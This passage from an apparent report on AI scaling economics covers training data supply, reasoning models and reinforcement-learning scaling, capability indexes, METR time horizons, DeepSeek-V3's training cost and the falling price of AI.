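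Good synthetic text also takes compute to produce. Epoch AI considers a developer that uses its best existing model to write the training text for a new model with N parameters and ten times the training compute. If both models are balanced, the existing one has N/√10 parameters and uses 2N/√10, or 0.63N, FLOP to write a token. Epoch AI assumes that step-by-step reasoning uses ten times as much inference compute and raises the quality of the text to the new model's level. Each token then takes 6.3N FLOP to write and 6N to train on, so writing the text roughly doubles the project's compute.

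For the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, generating the missing 520 trillion tokens this way would increase the compute by about two thirds. By the corrected formula, a developer could instead reach the same loss with 300 trillion tokens, a larger model and about a third more compute. But that model would have nearly four times as many parameters, so synthetic text could still take less compute overall if the model is heavily used. Epoch AI called its estimate very speculative, and in 2024 it knew of no frontier model whose pretraining had successfully used the technique at scale.

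### Images and video

Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image and per second of video, these add roughly 400 trillion tokens. Together with 300 trillion tokens of text, that is still less than 820 trillion. Audio adds at most another 100 trillion tokens. The figure of 22 is a guess about future efficiency. One model from 2024 used 1,024 tokens per image, while the most compact methods used 32.

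Epoch AI's range for 2030 runs from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, allowing for uncertainty about quality, repetition and growth. To reach the top of the range, Epoch AI starts with 6 quadrillion tokens of text, images and video, doubles them for growth, discards 80 percent as poor quality and assumes ten passes through the rest. The bottom of the range is enough for a balanced training run of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than a third of the forecast.

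These totals count a video token as equal to a text token, which is doubtful for a model meant to write or reason. In some experiments, training on speech and text together improved results, but Epoch AI notes that research on learning across different kinds of data is scarce. Images and video will clearly help models that have to understand them, but it is much less certain that they can make up for a shortage of text.

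### Dataset sizes since Llama 3

Published dataset sizes show no slowdown in growth up to 2025. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024. In 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and Meta used 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Both totals match or exceed 2.4-fold growth from Llama 3. In 2026, Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 per active parameter, which suggests that Reflection had not run out of text.

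This evidence comes mainly from companies that release their models for download. OpenAI and Google didn't publish the dataset sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so a shortage at a leading closed developer could go unnoticed. Lovelace and colleagues argue that data is already the bottleneck, because developers filter more strictly, repeat their best text and collect datasets for subjects such as mathematics. These practices suggest that good text is scarce, but they don't show that scarcity has delayed a model.

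In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues wrongly forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the supply fivefold, after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections of books and papers. They raised it by another factor of two to five because models can train on the same text more than once. Epoch AI expects electric power, and then chip manufacturing capacity, to limit training runs before data does.

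## GPT-4.5, reasoning models and what extra compute buys

Even with enough text to train on, a bigger pretraining run isn't always the best use of a developer's money. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after pretraining it with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. It was also expensive. *GPT 4.5*, an online note on the model, lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

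The tenfold figure is uncertain. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the team was aiming for a tenfold jump and had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough chips. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times its estimate for GPT-4, and labels both numbers low-precision. When a developer publishes too few details, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If it used that method here, and GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its compute, the estimate is too low.

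GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were consistent with the scaling laws. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this estimate predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

GPT-4.5's real problem was competition from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI had introduced the first, o1, in September 2024. In late 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models, and Anthropic compared some of them with scores on its own capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results.

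| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Better pretraining gave GPT-4.5 a 10-point lead over GPT-4o. But o1, with the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, gained more than 15 points from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to new reasoning methods, which made tripling post-training compute help at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as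 for post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning, so tripling post-training compute added far less to the total.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining compute would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training compute would cost only another $4 million. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute, so the developer could spend $22 million instead of $202 million.

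OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but reinforcement learning on a larger model takes longer and requires more experiments. OpenAI also needed suitable training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

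Chips were also scarce. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size that the old pattern implied for GPT-5, would occupy roughly 320,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. The smaller final run doesn't mean that OpenAI used less compute overall, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

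### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, and by its own estimates it did. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, had the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
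| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |

All five figures are estimates. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would cost about $1.8 billion on H100s rented at the October 2026 transaction price, assuming 40 percent utilization.

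From GPT-4 to Grok-3, the largest estimated training run grew 22-fold in 23 months, or almost exactly fivefold a year. From Grok-3 to GPT-6 Astra, it only doubled in 19 months, a rate of about 1.6-fold a year. If growth had continued at fivefold a year after Grok-3, the largest run of September 2026 would have used about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI still reported a fivefold annual rise in training compute in November 2026, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. That trend covers the whole period since 2020 and several top models at each point, so a slowdown in the last year and a half barely changes it. A larger run could also be missing from the record, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. On the available evidence, the fivefold trend held until early 2025,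 and the largest known run has since fallen well below it.

The best models haven't always needed the largest runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" allows for larger runs behind Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them.

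The totals also mix different kinds of work. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI adds pretraining and later training together and counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the large model's compute.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

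In pretraining, every token of text gives the model the correct answer to one prediction. In reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model has to write an entire solution before a program checks the answer. Suppose the model attempts a math problem 16 times and succeeds in 4. If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. The training program then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from them.

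Each token takes a third more compute than in pretraining (8N FLOP instead of 6N) because the model has to generate it before training on it. Chips also usually run less efficiently when they generate text.

Developers began with small amounts of reinforcement learning and increased them quickly. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute matches pretraining in eight months, and tripling it after that would double total compute. By 2026 reinforcement learning could be the larger stage, as it was for Beam when measured in chip-hours.

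The other newer way to use compute is to have the model reason for longer before it answers. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer generates 21 times as many tokens as one that writes only the answer. Reinforcement learning makes the extra tokens worthwhile by teaching the model to try different approaches and correct its mistakes. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are therefore hard to separate, because a model trained to reason usually also costs more per answer.

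### ScaleRL and the ceiling

Developers could predict the loss of a large pretraining run from small ones. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues looked for a similar rule for reinforcement learning. They did most of the work at Meta and used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s.

The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 math problems, keeping 1,000 of them aside for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the team recorded the share of correct answers. They tried changes to the training method in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours, combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then removed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 hours to see whether each still helped. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

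R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of correct answers after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made half its gain at C_mid, 75 percent at three times that compute, 90 percent at nine times and 99 percent at 99 times.

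To test the formula, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and correctly extended it to 45,000. Even the longest of these runs was small by commercial standards, since reinforcement learning for Beam took about 7 million chip-hours.

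Kaplan's power law lets the loss keep shrinking toward zero, but a share of correct answers can't rise above 100 percent. Khatri and colleagues also found that the S-shaped curve gave more stable fits than a power law. But the two shapes are more closely related than they look. Once C is much larger than C_mid, the formula reduces to

A − R ≈ (A − R₀) × (C_mid/C)^B

so the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power law, just as the reducible loss does in the Chinchilla formula.

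ScaleRL's ceiling was 61 percent. The formula applies to one model and one set of problems, and more compute meant training on the same problems again. Problems that the model always or never solves add nothing to its training, which probably helps explain why the ceiling was well below 100 percent.

Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, where small rounding differences had been disturbing the training, raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Other changes, such as letting one group of chips generate new attempts while another was still updating the parameters, only helped the model reach the ceiling sooner. A method that did better in a short run could have a lower ceiling and do worse in a long one.

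Model size mattered most. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers the study, the mixture-of-experts model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer close to the ceiling can therefore gain more from pretraining a better base model than from further training of the old one.

### Ord's argument and the replies

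Toby Ord, who had criticized the returns in the original scaling laws, thinks that reinforcement learning scales even worse. He estimates in an essay that an hour of reinforcement learning can teach a model only a thousandth to a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining. In the ScaleRL setup, for example, each attempt could run to 14,336 tokens of reasoning and solution, but the model learned only whether the result was right. Pretraining on a text of that length would have given it thousands of correct next tokens to learn from.

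By this account, reinforcement learning looked cheap in 2024 and 2025 because developers were starting from almost nothing. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord estimated in February 2026 that developers could scale it up about tenfold before it cost as much as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He expected a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He also expected developers to divide their compute according to how much each use helps, and gave 3:1:2 as a possible ratio for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. If each doubling of the compute for a given use adds a fixed amount of capability, which can differ between uses, the best shares are proportional to those amounts. At 3:1:2, doubling the compute for reinforcement learning alone brings a sixth of the gain from doubling all three.

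Ord argues that most of the recent progress in reasoning came from using more compute each time a model runs. Training is paid for once, so a $100 million run adds ten cents to each of a billion answers, and less if people ask more questions. If longer reasoning adds ten cents to an answer, that cost recurs with every answer. The model becomes more capable only for customers who can afford the extra tokens, and the developer needs more chips as usage grows.

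Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this explanation. The length of the tasks AI can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months, or grown about tenfold a year. The cost per task could therefore rise tenfold a year without making AI more expensive relative to people paid by the hour. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. An answer that requires an expensive amount of reasoning today may therefore be cheap a year later, although the newest abilities will still start out expensive.

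Ord also thought that adding compute was "running out of steam" for pretraining, but developments since February 2026 are evidence against this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and had fallen below 0.8 by November 2026. Getting from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76, the loss at which Pachocki says OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics began, would have taken more than five years at the old rate but takes nine months at the new one.

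Reasoning can't explain the improvement, because it doesn't lower this measure of loss. Pretraining itself improved, but better methods may have contributed more than added compute, given how slowly the largest known runs have grown. Ord's claim was narrower, about the returns from adding chips, so it could still be right. He also allows that new ways of using compute may keep replacing exhausted ones.

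### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are a poor record of progress over several years. Old models score near zero on hard tests and new ones near 100 percent on easy tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

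score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a percentage between 0 and 100. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is high for benchmarks whose questions are similarly hard.

Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The formula depends only on differences, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences. On this scale GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 had 2.09 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2.09, GPT-4.5 would score 50 percent and GPT-5 about 64 percent. The published index uses the same method but a scale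 with larger numbers.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the published index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

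One number can't describe everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Because the index includes only what the benchmarks test, it also misses abilities that developers and testers have neglected.

### METR's time horizons

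METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

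The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a consistent error in the completion times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

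Horizons in actual work are much shorter than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at an 80 percent success rate, estimated from index scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their companies. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Unlike benchmark tasks, much office work lacks clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

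### Separating compute from other causes

Ho and colleagues fitted the index without data on compute or release dates, so it can be used to study the effect of compute without assuming that effect in advance. But the rise in the index doesn't by itself show what caused it, and neither does the rise in METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its index score fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can grade.

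Epoch AI points out in an analysis of the acceleration that developers increased reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer and improved their methods during the same months. The speedup was concentrated in programming and mathematics, the subjects developers had chosen for reinforcement learning. This suggests the new training mattered, but doesn't show how much of the gain came from its compute and how much from better tasks. The timing doesn't show this either, because Epoch AI's best estimate is that the index began to rise faster in April 2024, five months before o1. Models without reasoning are also an imperfect comparison group, because leading developers increasingly trained their best models to reason.

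Comparisons in which less changes at once give stronger evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, so most of their improvement must have come after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the general point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. The Llama 3 family and the ScaleRL runs come closer to a controlled experiment on compute, because Meta's methods changed little from one run to the next. They show that more compute helps when the method stays the same, but they are too small or too old to show how much of the 2026 gains came from compute.

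AI itself may be another cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speedup. That would explain how capabilities could accelerate while the largest known training runs grew more slowly. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

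## DeepSeek-V3: the cost of a training run and the effect of cheaper AI on demand

Better methods might let developers train good models with far fewer chips, which would give them less reason to buy more. Investors feared this in January 2025 because of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose training had reportedly cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek, which is backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the model in December 2024. On many tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of the time.

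### The arithmetic behind $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies the chip-hours of the final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

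DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Each trillion tokens of pretraining took 3.7 days on this cluster, so all 14.8 trillion took about 55 days.

These numbers fit the size of the model, though some people doubted them. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The rule of six gives 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, or 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is higher, so the true utilization was lower, perhaps 23 percent. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on H800s, a range that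 includes both figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported total.

Training Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and on better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates the Llama model's performance as comparable to V3's or worse. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 88.5 percent on MMLU and the Llama model 88.6. The two training sets were almost the same size, but the Llama model used all 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3. The number of active parameters therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours.

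Using so few parameters per token is difficult because the experts sit on different chips. If the model sends most tokens to a few experts, the other chips have to wait. Developers usually prevented this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the model sends a token to. After every training step, it lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating, which reduced the delays caused by the H800's slow connections.

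### What the figure leaves out

The technical report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove or change one part of a design to see whether it helps. The figure also excludes failed runs, salaries and the collection of training text. V3 learned some of its reasoning from the output of a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU hours spent on V3's post-training can't include training that model. Reinforcement learning alone took 100,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, one of the models in that series.

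The figure also does not show the cost of owning the cluster. At $40,000 per chip, as in the earlier example, 2,048 chips would cost about $82 million. On the same assumption, the amortized cost of the run is $4.1 million, so $2 an hour was a reasonable price for using the chips.

Research is probably the largest expense that the cost of a final training run leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $1.8 billion going to inference and $5 billion to research and training. Only about $500 million of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released. Most of the $500 million was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the middle of each range and a rent of about $2.10 per GPU-hour, that run cost roughly $400 million. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI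 showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter of that year.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and training compute | Share for final runs |
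|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

At these shares, a final run of $5.6 million would correspond to $25 million to $58 million of research and training compute. This is only a rough guide to DeepSeek's budget, because the shares cover all the models a company released in a year. The shares are also well below what Cottier and colleagues implied in 2024, when they assumed that a whole project used at most four times the compute of its final run. Part of the gap arises because a company's research budget also pays for models it never releases and for ideas that may be useful years later.

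A company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can read their publications, train on their models' output, or know that something is possible. MiniMax fits this pattern. It devoted the largest share to final runs, and according to Anthropic it extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's would also be about 12 percent if its video models were excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

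The comparison that alarmed people in 2025 set the cost of one DeepSeek training run, a few million dollars, against OpenAI's whole budget of billions. It is fairer to compare V3 with GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $14 million to $69 million, or 2.5 to 12 times as much as training V3.

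### Where the money goes

Cottier and colleagues broke down the cost of developing GPT-4, Gemini and other leading models of 2023 and earlier. Server components other than the AI chips accounted for 15 to 22 percent, the connections between machines for 9 to 13 percent, and energy for 2 to 6 percent. Chips and staff made up the remaining share, roughly 60 to 75 percent, and each cost tens of millions of dollars per model.

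More recent figures cover whole companies. Epoch AI compiled them from Anthropic's reported finances and from the stock market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
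| Other | | 27% | 15% |

Compute made up 57 to 70 percent of expenses at all three. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Cottier and colleagues, who counted only the development of single models and left out inference. But staff costs are clearly no longer on the same scale as compute costs. An AI company that saves on compute, its largest expense, can use the money to buy more compute, lower its prices or reduce its losses.

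### Algorithmic progress

V3 is an example of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers measure it by comparing the compute an older and a newer method need for the same result. If the older method needs 10²⁵ FLOP and the newer one needs 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is fivefold.

Comparing two models is a poor way to estimate how much training efficiency improves each year. V3 came out in December 2024, five months after Llama 3's largest model, and was trained with about one-eleventh of the compute. That difference doesn't measure five months of progress in the field, because V3 uses a mixture of experts, a design researchers had used since at least 2017, and Meta had chosen a simpler one.

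Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. In essence, they fitted a scaling law in which a given number of parameters or tokens becomes more effective every year:

L = E + A/(N × gᵗ)^α + B/(D × hᵗ)^β

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, g is the factor by which each parameter's contribution grows per year, and h is the same factor for each token. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of g × h a year. The estimated halving time is about eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to three, and the range corresponds to factors between 1.8 and 5.3.

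Later estimates are much higher. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which groups models by their scores on capability indexes and tracks how the minimum training compute needed to reach each level has fallen.

The two estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so they missed the gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training. Scher tracked the cheapest model at each level, whereas the first company to reach that level was trying to get there quickly, with little regard for cost. A developer catching up can also train on the output of stronger models, as DeepSeek did with R1, and the total doesn't include the compute used to train those models. A reasoning model can make up for less training by writing more tokens per answer, which moves part of the cost from training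 to inference. Some of the gain may not be real, because developers can tune small models to do well on familiar tests.

Other developers catching up quickly therefore doesn't mean that the leading ones can do without chips. The leaders have no stronger model to learn from and have to find out which methods work. The rate of three is probably a better guide for them, though it is old and barely covers post-training.

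### Nvidia's fall on January 27, 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. On January 27, its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that day, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at that time.

Investors reasoned that American companies were buying billions of dollars' worth of chips because the best models seemed to require them. DeepSeek had come close to matching those models with about 2,000 inferior chips and a few million dollars. Investors concluded that if other companies copied its published methods, they could produce the same AI with a fraction of the hardware, and Nvidia would sell less.

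Part of this was the mistaken comparison between the cost of a single run and a yearly budget. The technical report, which stated what its figure excluded, had been public for a month. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had also suggested that the company still needed advanced chips. In an interview quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, he said, "Money has never been the problem for us," and named the ban on shipments of advanced chips as the problem.

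The rest of the argument depends on the assumption that people would want about the same amount of AI after it became cheaper. According to the Epoch AI estimates used in the earlier table of chip sales, buyers spent $38.5 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending didn't collapse as investors had feared, but it might have grown even faster without DeepSeek's methods, so the increase alone doesn't prove them wrong.

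### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Whether cheaper AI raises or lowers spending depends partly on how fast the price falls. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each score at each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

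In early 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to offer a new ability can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up.

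The price of AI can fall without an equal fall in the computing it needs. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate algorithmic efficiency, they looked only at open models, where competition limits margins, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left a gain of about threefold a year, close to the older estimate for training. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, the economist Nils Lehr similarly objected that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the price cuts.

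Other methods give a much slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half each year. Without the adjustment, they fell only 10 percent, because companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale and tend to launch a better one instead. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that stay expensive, while Roodman follows the cheapest model at each score.

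Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than the price per token fell. The quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated yearly rate of price decline by two thirds. Roodman's 13-fold figure is therefore best read as the saving for a buyer who wants last year's performance and switches to the cheapest model that provides it, which many buyers don't do.

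### The elasticity test

Spending is price times quantity. If the price falls 13-fold and use rises 20-fold, spending changes by a factor of 20 ÷ 13, or 1.54, an increase of about half. The price elasticity of demand expresses the same relationship as a single number, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. For large changes,

elasticity = ln(growth in use) ÷ ln(fall in price)

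which in this example is ln 20 ÷ ln 13, or 1.17. Spending rises when the elasticity is above 1 and falls when it is below 1.

| Growth in use after a 13-fold fall in price | Elasticity | Spending compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 0.63 | 38% |
| 13× | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20× | 1.17 | 154% |
| 100× | 1.80 | 769% |

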